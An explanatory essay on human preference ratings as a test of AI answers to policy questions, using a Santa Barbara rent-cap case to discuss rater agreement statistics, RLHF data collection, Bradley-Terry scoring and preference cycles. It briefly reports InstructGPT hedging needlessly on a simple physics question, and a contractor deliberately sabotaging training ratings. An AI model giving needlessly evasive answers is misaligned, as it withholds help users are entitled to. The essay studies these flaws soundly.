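# Human rater judgement as a test of AI answers to policy questions

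## Policy questions, human raters, and why agreement is not accuracy

Human raters are people whom AI developers pay or ask to judge the output of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A rater usually sees two or more answers to the same question and says which is better, which is called a preference judgement. Developers collect many of these judgements, both to train new models and to test them. The method is safest where someone can check the raters afterwards, as in arithmetic or programming. There are few such checks for policy analysis, meaning advice on what a government or another public body should do, so the raters' opinion may be the only test an answer gets.

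Suppose a city council asks a model whether to cap rents. A rater sees two answers and picks one. The first recommends a cap tied to inflation, because rising rents are pushing out long-standing tenants. The second advises against a cap, because landlords will take flats off the market, and proposes faster building permits instead. Both are about a page long, cite studies and read well.

The model and the rater are invented, but Santa Barbara, California, spent most of 2026 on the question. The Santa Barbara Independent's *The Long Road to Santa Barbara's Rent Stabilization Ordinance* (2026) describes how the council froze rents in January, hired a consultant in March and settled on a yearly limit on rent increases of 60 percent of the Consumer Price Index (the usual measure of inflation) or 3 percent, whichever is lower. The council adopted the limit four to three at the end of September.

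It is hard to say how often public bodies put questions like this to a model, but the available evidence points to modest use. *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis*, published in the journal AI & Society in May 2026, draws on a survey sent to 554 analysts at 94 British think tanks and in-depth interviews with eight analysts. It concludes that generative AI plays a "rather insignificant role". Analysts used it for menial tasks and some help with publication, but developed the ideas and policy proposals themselves. Inside government, the *Civil Service People Survey 2025* asked British officials how much time AI tools saved them. In the median organisation, 27 percent reported saving an hour or more a week, and in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 57 percent did. These figures are the officials' own estimates and cover every kind of civil service work.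 Tools made for policy staff already existed in 2024. According to the Institute for Government, more than 1,000 officials had Redbox that year, a program that summarises the recommendations in policy papers. Most of this use is summarising and sorting, rather than advice on questions such as whether to cap rents.

### The five parts of a policy answer

An answer to the council includes facts about the present, predicted effects, a weighting of competing values, a view of what is legally and administratively feasible, and a way of presenting all this. Different evidence is relevant to judging each of these parts.

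The facts are the easiest to check. California limits yearly rent increases for many homes to 5 percent plus inflation, with a ceiling of 10 percent, according to New Santa Ana's *New study finds that rents rose faster in Santa Ana's rent‑controlled units* (2026). Without a local limit, Santa Barbara's landlords could raise rents by up to 8.6 percent, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Santa Barbara to Extend Rent Freeze Leading Up to Potential Referendum* (2026). If that figure comes from the state formula, inflation was 3.6 percent, and the city's cap would have been about 2.2 percent. An answer that told the council to expect increases of 3 percent would be wrong, and a rater who had both rules could show it in a minute.

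Other factual claims cannot be graded as simply true or false. Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, had language models judge claims against the research reports behind them. They used six grades of truthfulness to distinguish, for instance, a partly inaccurate claim from an unsupported one. The baseline systems they tested were right on 48 to 54 percent of claims, which is poor given that this part of the work is supposed to be checkable.

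Predicted effects are harder to check, because nobody can observe the same city in the same years without a cap. Researchers instead use similar cities or exempt buildings for comparison, and their results are consistent with both answers the rater is comparing. *A Look at Municipal Rental Rules and What Happened Next* (2026), an opinion article in the Santa Barbara Independent, draws on a study of four decades of rent control in New Jersey that found little measurable change in rents, in the quantity or quality of housing, or in home values. In Santa Ana, California, the consultancy Beacon Economics found that rents rose faster in controlled buildings than in exempt ones between 2022 and 2025, by 1.6 percentage points for one-bedroom flats and 2.6 for two-bedroom ones. An association of estate agents commissioned that study, and it compared older controlled buildings with newer exempt ones,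 so their rents might have changed at different rates regardless of the law.

Konstantin Kholodilin of the German Institute for Economic Research conducted a broader review. According to a second-hand account, Information Press' *Global research links rent control to higher costs for unregulated tenants*, he found lower rents in controlled flats in 89 of 101 studies, by about 9.4 percent on average, but most studies also reported some harm, such as more expensive flats outside the controls. The answer in favour of the cap and the answer against it can therefore both cite his review truthfully. A rater can check whether an answer reports the evidence fairly and admits a sensible amount of doubt, but can't check whether its forecast was right until years later, if at all.

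No later observation can settle how much weight each value should get. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Santa Barbara City Council Adopts Rent Stabilization Ordinance in Milestone 4-3 Vote* (2026) describes how two councillors who both wanted the cap nearly defeated it in September because they disagreed about exemptions. Meagan Harmon wanted to exempt certain affordable homes, including those tied to Section 8, the federal rent subsidy for people on low incomes. Otherwise, she argued, landlords would turn away tenants with Section 8 vouchers, and more than 1,500 voucher holders were already on the waiting list. Wendy Santamaria feared that the exemption would leave Section 8 tenants without protection. Part of this dispute is a forecast about landlords, and data could narrow that part. But even if they had agreed on exactly how many landlords would drop out, they would still have had to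 choose between people waiting for a home and people living in a bad one. An answer can go wrong on that choice by hiding it or by silently using weights that the council does not hold, but not by failing to match a fact.

Statutes, court rulings, the city's staff and budget, and later events are better tests of feasibility than rater judgement. Santa Barbara's temporary freeze confused tenants and landlords and prompted a wave of illegal rent increases. After the September vote, opponents of the permanent cap gathered more than 9,000 signatures for a referendum, and the city put the cap on hold. An answer that recommended the cap without mentioning referendums would have left out what mattered most over the next two months.

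The remaining part is presentation, which covers order, length, tone and clarity. It should be judged by what readers take away, so a councillor who finishes the page should know what the answer recommends and how firmly. A rater can judge much of this without knowing anything about housing, so it is also the easiest part to reward by mistake. In *Evaluative Misalignment in LLM-Supported Policy Analysis*, Yang and Zhu (2026) describe two cases from their own work, one on coding qualitative material and one on summarising policy, and warn that plausible or high-scoring outputs may still lack the reasoning that the task needs. They call their account preliminary.

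A preference judgement combines all five parts into a single choice, so nobody can tell from it whether the rater rewarded a correct account of state law or a forecast that matched their hunch about landlords.

### What counts as a policy question

Whether Santa Barbara's council should adopt a rent cap depends on facts, moral judgements, forecasts and law. How much a landlord there may add to the rent this year is a factual question, with a correct answer that can be looked up. Whether it is unjust to limit what people charge for their own property is a purely moral question, which someone could answer without knowing what any rents are.

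AI companies also use the word "policy" for their own content rules, such as a ban on helping people build weapons. A rater looking for "policy violations" compares an answer with a rulebook, and high agreement on that task gives no information about ratings of advice on rents. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model being trained. For business policies, Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of raters who split over whether a customer-service bot should offer a refund at once or first push for troubleshooting. Tallam thinks the company must decide this itself rather than leave it to a majority vote among hired raters.

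### Training on ratings and testing with them

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers, and the developer uses their judgements to train a second model, called a reward model. It predicts how much raters would like a given answer and expresses this as a single number. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. During this training, the reward model scores answers in place of the raters, and it scores far more than they could read.

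Raters are also used to test finished models. They compare the models' answers, and the developer or an outside body reports which model they preferred. If raters overvalue confident forecasts about rents, training on their judgements produces a model that makes more confident forecasts, while testing with those judgements doesn't change the model and misleads only the people who read the result. If similar raters are used for both, the test will probably miss the fault, because the developer has trained the model to please raters like those who now mark it.

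### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgements of the same answer agree. Validity is how well a judgement measures what its users want to measure, which here is the quality of the analysis.

Tallam describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, but another fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the deadline. They disagree because they are judging different things. If both had used a checklist that covered only the eligibility rules, they would have agreed to pass the answer, even though the citizen would still have missed the deadline.

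Suppose that in mid-November 2026 five raters check the sentence "Santa Barbara's rent cap takes effect in January 2027." All five remember the September vote, or look it up, and mark the sentence as correct. They agree perfectly, but the sentence is false because the referendum petition had by then stopped the cap from taking effect. A rater who read that week's news would catch the error, but five more raters with the same reading habits as the first five would not.

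Reliability still matters, because ratings that depend on who happens to give them cannot track quality closely. But the second step, from agreement to accuracy, needs evidence of its own, and for policy analysis that evidence is hard to get. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that for abstract concepts there are no directly observable labels, accepted by everyone, against which to check a measurement. They borrow several substitutes from the social sciences. Their own worked example is text that demeans social groups, but the substitutes carry over to the council's question:

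- Content validity is about coverage. A rating form that never mentions feasibility leaves out a fifth of the answer, and perhaps the fifth that sinks the cap.
- Discriminant validity is about keeping apart things that differ. If ratings rise and fall with an answer's length, or with the rater's opinion of landlords, they are measuring something other than analysis.
- Predictive validity is about later events. If the answers that raters preferred in 2026 turn out to contain the better forecasts, that counts in the ratings' favour.

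Wallach and colleagues also criticise the habit of building a measuring instrument from a loose idea without first writing down what the idea covers. They note that in two well-known tests for stereotypes in language models, paid online workers had only a general definition of "stereotype" and had to rely on their own understanding of the word. A rater asked only "which answer is better?" must likewise rely on their own understanding of "better".

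### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers can at least put a number on reliability, though the obvious number misleads. Say that two raters each accept or reject 100 answers about rent caps:

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A accepts | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater A rejects | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 75 answers, so raw agreement is 75 percent. But both accept most of what they see. If A had accepted 80 percent at random and B 85 percent, both would have accepted 0.80 × 0.85 = 68 percent of the answers and both would have rejected 0.20 × 0.15 = 3 percent. Luck alone would have produced 71 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa expresses what the raters achieved above luck as a share of what they could have achieved above it:

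(0.75 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.14

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The figure is low because both raters rejected only five of the 30 answers that at least one of them rejected (see table). A council that wants to be warned about bad advice should care most about those 30.

Real data can look much like this. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), pairs of raters agreed on 68 to 77 percent of items, yet Fleiss' kappa, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two raters, was only 0.09 for Indonesian, 0.13 for Bengali and 0.28 for Korean. Most raters answered "yes" on about four fifths of the items, so chance agreement was about 67 percent. The researchers argue that kappa is too harsh here and that their raters were not working at random. A low kappa does not prove that raters guessed,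 but it leaves little proof of shared judgement, because there were few failures on which the raters could have shown it.

Raw agreement and kappa can rank the same sets of outputs in opposite orders. For *FFE-Hallu* (2026), two native Persian speakers labelled what models wrote about idioms as correct, incorrect or hallucinated (made up). They agreed on 94 percent of Qwen3-235B's outputs and 91.5 percent of GPT-4.1's, but kappa was 0.58 for Qwen3-235B and 0.84 for GPT-4.1. These figures imply that chance agreement was around 86 percent for Qwen3-235B and 47 percent for GPT-4.1. The researchers read the raw figures as a sign that crude inventions are easy to spot and plausible ones hard, which may well be true, but kappa does not support it.

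Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters, allows for missing judgements, and can count small disagreements on a graded scale as less serious than large ones. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Three people marked errors in machine-written texts for *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026). Their alpha on how the competing systems compared was 0.90 overall and 0.81 for incorrect facts. It was near zero or negative for passages marked "misleading", where a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. In an answer about rent control, a wrong figure for the current rent limit is an incorrect fact, while a slanted summary of the research is closer to a misleading passage.

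For numerical ratings, such as marks out of ten, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or error. A value near 1 means it hardly matters who does the marking, and a value near 0 means the marks barely reflect differences between the answers. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.996 for nine raters, but that figure describes the average of all nine, which is steadier than any one person's marks.

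None of these coefficients would reveal that the five raters missed the referendum, since a shared mistake counts as agreement. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers that evaluated long machine-written texts. More than half did not even report whether their human reviewers agreed, and fewer than a third explained how disagreements were resolved.

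## How raters' preferences are collected

Before anyone calculates kappa or the other coefficients, a developer has decided which questions to ask, whom to hire as raters, what to tell them and how much of each judgement to keep. The usual procedure dates from 2017 and was first used with video clips rather than text.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train simulated robots and Atari players without writing a formula for good behaviour. They showed people two clips of one to two seconds each and asked which was better. Contractors had a task description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds to judge each pair. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 choices, made in less than an hour. They estimated that 5,000 choices cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.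 Comparing policy answers would cost much more, because two one-page answers about rent caps take minutes to read and longer to check against state law.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to language models, using judgements bought from Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They gave Scale written instructions and about 100 example comparisons, but agreed with its raters only 38 percent of the time in one task and 46 percent in another. Guessing would have produced 25 percent agreement, so the figures corrected for chance, as in kappa, are about 0.17 and 0.28. The researchers noted that many comparisons had no clearly correct choice, especially when the two texts were very similar.

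Three years later, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used the method to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describes the collection in enough detail for a reader to follow a judgement from the prompt to the stored label.

### From the prompt to the stored label

Collecting preferences starts with choosing the questions. Ouyang and colleagues began with prompts that their raters wrote, because customers rarely sent the older models anything that looked like an instruction. Later they mostly used prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's online test page, taking at most 200 from each customer. They trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts. Nearly half of these were requests for a piece of writing, such as a story. Only 3.9 percent of the test-set prompts were requests for advice of any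 kind. Questions like the Santa Barbara council's must have been rare, so the reward model had to score policy advice mainly by what it had learned from other tasks.

The developer then samples several answers to each prompt from its own models, in this case between four and nine. Raters can only compare those answers. If none of the answers about the rent cap mentions that opponents can force a referendum, no ranking will reward a model for mentioning it.

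To judge the answers, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Candidates had to flag sensitive passages, rank answers, write replies to delicate prompts, and name the topics or cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. The pass mark was roughly 75 percent agreement with the researchers on flagging and ranking, and about 6 out of 7 for the written replies. The tests did not cover economics, law or any other specialist subject.

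According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, developers typically screen raters by how often they agree with one another and with experts. For InstructGPT, the researchers used their own judgements in place of experts'. A candidate who ranked answers about rents by the quality of their forecasts could therefore fail for disagreeing with a researcher who ranked them by clarity. The screening did not clearly increase agreement among raters. The screened contractors agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, while a second group, hired from the same suppliers without the test, agreed 77 percent of the time (though the two groups may not have judged the same answers). If chance alone would produce agreement on half of such choices, 73 percent corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

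The raters then received written instructions to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, with examples of each. Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness first when rating answers for training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. In borderline cases, raters had to ask themselves which answer they would prefer from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you with this task". That is an odd standard for policy advice, because a council may need to hear that its preferred plan will end in a referendum.

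The instructions given to raters can affect the model's behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. When they asked it what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. The evidence on rent control really is mixed, and raters given the same instruction might prefer an answer that lists every doubt to one that weighs them.

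On the rating screen, contractors gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. The researchers also collected marks for invented facts, but not for forecast quality or feasibility. Finally, the contractors ranked all the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed.

For quality control, Ouyang and colleagues answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and generally told them to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. But to save money, they had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each, so nobody can tell whether a second rater would have disagreed.

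For training, a ranking of four answers becomes six pairs, and a ranking of nine becomes 36. The reward model learns only from the prompt, the preferred answer and the other answer in each pair. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties, so a rater's judgement that the two rent-cap answers were equally good had no effect on the reward model. Christiano and colleagues had counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded only the pairs that a rater could not compare.

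### What each rating format keeps

Suppose the model also wrote a third answer for the council, which lists arguments on both sides and recommends nothing, and a fourth, which recommends the cap but gets the state's limit wrong. A rater could record an opinion of the four answers in several ways:

| Format | What the rater records | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | The cap answer is better than the permits answer | The reason, the size of the difference, and whether either answer is good enough to use |
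| Ranking | Cap, permits, both sides, wrong limit | The reasons and the gaps between places |
| Numerical scale | Cap 5, permits 4, both sides 4, wrong limit 2 | The reasons, and any guarantee that another rater's 5 means the same |
| Rubric | State limit correct: yes. Referendum mentioned: no | Everything that the rubric's writer did not think of |

Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. This is an advantage, but the finding comes from short clips of robots and games. A comparison also doesn't record how strong a preference is. The record is the same whether a rater slightly prefers the cap answer's style or thinks that the permits answer would ruin the city.

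Ranking saves reading time because a rater who reads four answers produces six comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, since a rater who misreads the cap answer will misplace it in up to three of them. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate judgements, the reward model overfitted (learned its training examples too closely to do well on new ones) because pairs from the same ranking were so closely related. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

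Raters can use a numerical scale to show that every answer is poor, which they can't do by choosing or ranking answers. Ouyang and colleagues also collected numerical ratings, but trained the reward model only on the comparisons.

Rubrics come closest to separating the parts of a policy answer. A housing lawyer might give two points for the correct state limit, two for the risk of a referendum and one for evidence against the answer's own recommendation. A rater who knows little law could then apply the list. But the permits answer would get no credit for raising a serious problem that the lawyer overlooked. The points also weight some values over others. A lawyer who gives two points for protecting current tenants and one for attracting new building is making a political choice.

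### Bigger teams and hired professionals

Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small so that they could talk to its members. OpenAI's current projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document described in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media. In one project, Project Lily, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, rate the replies and criticise them in writing. They check, among other things, whether a reply flatters the user too much or makes ChatGPT seem human. Other contractors then review their work.

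Companies that supply raters now also advertise the raters' professional knowledge. Mercor, which provides contractors for this work, told Cox that it hires "experts" for their expertise and judgement. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions reports of pay above $50 an hour on some assignments.

Raters with a professional background don't always use it in the job. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a freelance journalist named Osborne described checking AI-generated videos for clarity, visual glitches and inappropriate content. He felt that he was "not using journalism skills at all". Khaleda Khan became a trainer for xAI's chatbot Grok after four to five months of looking for entry-level media work. A policy analyst hired by a developer to compare whole answers quickly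 might also make little use of their expertise. If the analyst wrote a rubric instead, cheaper raters or an automatic grader could apply that expertise many times.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference judgements remain central to safety training and to evaluation. They consider it possible that, as some people expect, these judgements will matter less as developers train models more on tasks with checkable answers.

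### Does the rater have a preference?

A stored label is useful only if the rater has a preference between the answers and the task captures it. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that either condition can be assumed. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question, asked at different times, were often only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A rater who has never thought about rent control can do the same, because the task requires choosing one of the two answers.

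Some people form a preference on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. They may react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality", or choose one option in a direct comparison but assign the other a higher value. A rater who has just read about evictions might prefer an answer recommending a rent cap, but prefer one recommending more building permits after reading about a housing shortage. Raters with firm preferences may still be judging different things. One may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean reassuring.

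Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful it would be to answer a request accurately and helpfully. The researchers searched for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 36 percent of the pairs were inconsistent. For PRISM, they report 20 percent in the main text but 55 percent in an appendix, apparently at the same similarity threshold, so the PRISM rate is hard to interpret.

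One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm, and a reworded version of it 0. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different marks to identical text. They judged that 25 showed no real preference and 14 showed one formed on the spot. One of the 14 was a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one rater marked 87 and then 54. A reader could see that reply as either balanced or evasive, and the same is true of the third answer to the council, which recommends nothing.

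These 44 cases were already inconsistent when the researchers selected them, so the proportions don't measure how often raters lack a preference. The researchers also relied partly on their view of which texts anyone could care about when they sorted the cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure to compare how consistent raters were across PluriHarms. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. When a rater had scored at least five prompts on a theme, the researchers divided the variance of those scores by the variance expected from random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores on privacy, for example, are as scattered as scores picked at random from everything that person rated. This is only a rough test of consistency, because a careful rater who thinks some privacy questions are harmless and others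 dangerous would also get a high ratio.

The researchers then split the raters at the median for consistency. The more consistent half gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's. In the abstract, Ghafouri and colleagues describe this gap as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters, but if both halves supplied about the same number of ratings, removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

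They also state, in the abstract and the main text, that filtering flips the majority label (harmful or not) for 18.6 percent of prompts. The details in their appendix are harder to reconcile with that figure. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority view. Compared with using all raters, the label flipped for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. Seventeen flips would be 18.6 percent only if there were about 91 prompts. They also did not draw from a random half of the raters, which would have shown how many labels flip just because the panel is different. The gap between the groups is therefore better evidence than the number of flips.

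Neither result shows that the consistent raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model, and they did not study policy advice.

### When mistakes average out

The best defence of current practice is that individual mistakes matter little when there are enough judgements. Suppose each rater picks the better of the two rent-cap answers 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority vote of five raters will then be right 68 percent of the time, and that of 101 raters about 98 percent. A reward model pools judgements in a similar way across thousands of prompts, even if each comparison has only one rater.

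Some evidence supports this defence. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted about 70 percent of choices correctly, whether or not they had trained on those raters' judgements, so they must have learned something the raters had in common, not just individual habits. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another.

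But adding raters can also make a mistake more likely. If 60 percent of raters prefer the worse answer because it makes a confident forecast, a majority of 101 raters will choose it about 98 percent of the time. The 13-point gap in PluriHarms suggests that inconsistent raters can err in one direction, since the less consistent raters were also more lenient. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming that raters answered at random 10 percent of the time, but this doesn't correct for bias because random answers favour neither side.

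Averaging also cannot create an opinion that no rater held. If raters have no view on rent caps, a large sample of their choices will either split evenly or follow something irrelevant, such as which answer came first.

Developers can test fairly cheaply whether raters have real opinions by showing them some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5 percent of the items in a $5,000 job would add $250. This check detects a rater who picks the cap answer one week and the permits answer the next, but not one who always takes "helpful" to mean reassuring. It would be hard to replace the check with more selective hiring, because age, education, politics and the other traits they examined barely predicted which raters were inconsistent.

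### Two reported failures

A rater with firm opinions may still know too little to judge an answer. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes a December 2024 TechCrunch report on guidance for contractors rating Google's Gemini model at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. Under the old rule, contractors were to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Under the new one, they were not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a prompt if it was missing much of the information or involved harmful content that required special consent. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better.

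Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that the new wording asked them to rate only what they understood. It added that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. This defence is reasonable if Google keeps ratings of format separate from ratings of content. But a contractor who knows no housing law might give the permits answer 6 out of 7 because it is well organised. If someone averages that 6 with ratings from people who checked the law, the result measures neither format nor content.

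Some of the judgements collected for OpenAI may have been made by AI instead of the contractors. Cox spoke to three people working on OpenAI's projects, and all three said the rules banned using AI for reviews. Two said contractors had lost their jobs for it, and one of the three said colleagues used AI "all the time". Another contractor admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

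These accounts come from a few anonymous workers, so they don't reliably show how common the cheating is. They also don't prove that OpenAI's models got worse, a point International Business Times makes about a related worry. But this kind of cheating would be hard to see in the agreement figures. If many contractors gave the two rent-cap answers to the same chatbot, they would probably return similar verdicts, and agreement could rise even though fewer people had read the answers. The contractors who check for AI use may not use detection software, which an internal document calls unreliable. They look for repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work. When a rater only has to click on the better answer, there is no wording to check, so they have little to go on besides speed.

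Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose, to sabotage the training. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. This is truer of the random choices than of the sabotage, because a random choice adds no information on average, while a deliberately wrong choice cancels out an honest one. Where a comparison has only one rater, there is no honest choice to offset the wrong one.

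## How many judgements become one score

Raters supply choices, but a reward model has to output numbers. Developers usually get from choices to numbers with the Bradley-Terry rule, a close relative of the system that rates chess players from their results. It assumes that every answer has a score, s, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

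P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

This S-shaped curve is called the logistic function. If the scores are equal, A should get half of the choices. If A leads by one point, it should get 73 percent, and if it leads by two points, 88 percent. The expected split depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

To fit the scores, a developer starts with guesses and computes, for each stored choice, how probable the formula made the choice that the rater really made. The penalty for that choice, or loss, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

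loss = −ln P(preferred answer over the other answer)

The loss is close to zero when the formula gave the rater's choice a high probability, and it grows quickly as that probability approaches zero. A computer then adjusts the scores until the average loss is as small as possible.

Suppose 100 raters compare the rent-cap answer with the permits answer, and 60 prefer the cap. With equal scores, the average loss is 0.693. A two-point lead for the cap cuts the loss to 0.127 for the 60 choices that went its way, but raises it to 2.127 for the other 40, so the average is worse, at 0.927. The best lead is the one at which the formula predicts exactly the 60 percent that the developer observed:

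s(cap) − s(permits) = ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41

Two very different groups of raters could each choose the cap 60 percent of the time. In one group, everybody is unsure and would pick the cap six times out of ten if asked repeatedly. In the other, 60 people would always pick the cap and 40 would always pick permits. Asking everyone twice would reveal the difference, because unsure raters would repeat their choice only 52 percent of the time and firm raters would repeat it every time. But a reward model can't learn this difference from pooled, anonymous choices. The difference matters a good deal to the council, because better evidence might persuade people who are unsure, while two firm camps may simply want different things.

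Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not available to the reward model, including the rater's identity, a lapse of attention, and the criterion the rater had in mind. They also prove that choices alone cannot always show which answer raters value more on average. Suppose half of the raters value a rent cap 3 points above doing nothing, and the other half value it 1 point below. The cap then has the higher average value. If the first half instead value it 1 point above doing nothing and the other half 3 points below, it has the lower average value. The raters split 50 to 50 in both cases, so collecting more choices would not show which case is true.

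### Three answers and a cycle

With only two answers, the fitted scores at least agree with the majority. With three, they may not. Suppose the model's answers to the council recommend a rent cap (C), subsidies for new building (B) or housing vouchers (V), and the raters fall into three camps:

| Share of raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | C | B | V |
| 35% | B | V | C |
| 25% | V | C | B |

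Forty percent of raters rank the answers C, B, V; 35 percent rank them B, V, C; and 25 percent rank them V, C, B. C therefore beats B with 65 percent of the choices (40 + 25), B beats V with 75 percent (40 + 35), and V beats C with 60 percent (35 + 25). Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever answer comes first, most raters would have preferred one of the others.

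Scores cannot run in a circle. If C scores more than B, and B more than V, then C has to score more than V. The reward model must therefore contradict at least one majority, and the arithmetic of the loss determines which. If raters make the same number of comparisons for each pair, the loss is smallest when the formula predicts the right total of wins for every answer. Each answer takes part in two pairings, so the totals are:

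- B: 0.35 + 0.75 = 1.10
- C: 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05
- V: 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85

The scores that reproduce these totals are 0.134 for B, 0.067 for C and −0.202 for V. The totals come out right, but the individual pairings don't:

| Pairing | Raters' choices | Choices the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | 35% | 52% |
| B over V | 75% | 58% |
| C over V | 40% | 57% |

So the building subsidies rank first, although 65 percent of raters prefer the rent cap. The fitted scores reverse two of the three majority preferences. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, because any number of raters in the same proportions would produce the same scores.

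B leads because raters preferred it to V, the voucher answer, by a wide margin. If the developer had never sampled V, C would lead B by 0.62. C would also come first, by about 0.20, if raters had compared C with B twice as often as the other pairs. The developer chooses which answers to sample and pair, and these seemingly technical choices can determine whether the model recommends a cap or subsidies.

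A real reward model predicts a score from the text rather than keeping a separate entry for each answer, so what it learned from thousands of other questions would also raise or lower these three scores.

### An election that nobody called

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the example follows a general pattern. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Under those conditions, the fitted scores rank the answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that, with three candidates, gives two points to a voter's favourite and one to the second choice. For every 100 raters, B gets 40 × 1 + 35 × 2 = 110 points, C gets 105 and V gets 85, which are the win totals above multiplied by 100.

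Raters can manipulate a Borda count. The cap's supporters in the example sincerely rank B second, which puts B ahead of C. If 10 of the 40 pretended to prefer vouchers to subsidies, B would drop to 100 points, V would rise to 95, and C would win with 105. If more than 20 did so, vouchers would win, which is their least preferred result. A few contractors clicking on bad answers out of spite are unlikely to manipulate the result successfully, but an organised group that knew roughly how the others would vote might.

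The rule does no harm in one important case. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted scores rank answers by their average value to raters if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer (plus a mild technical condition). Slips of attention might well meet these conditions, but political disagreement probably doesn't, because a rent cap divides tenants from landlords much more sharply than faster permits do.

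One paper's example of the harm is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the federal aid for low-income students. Training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This saves most users a few seconds, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

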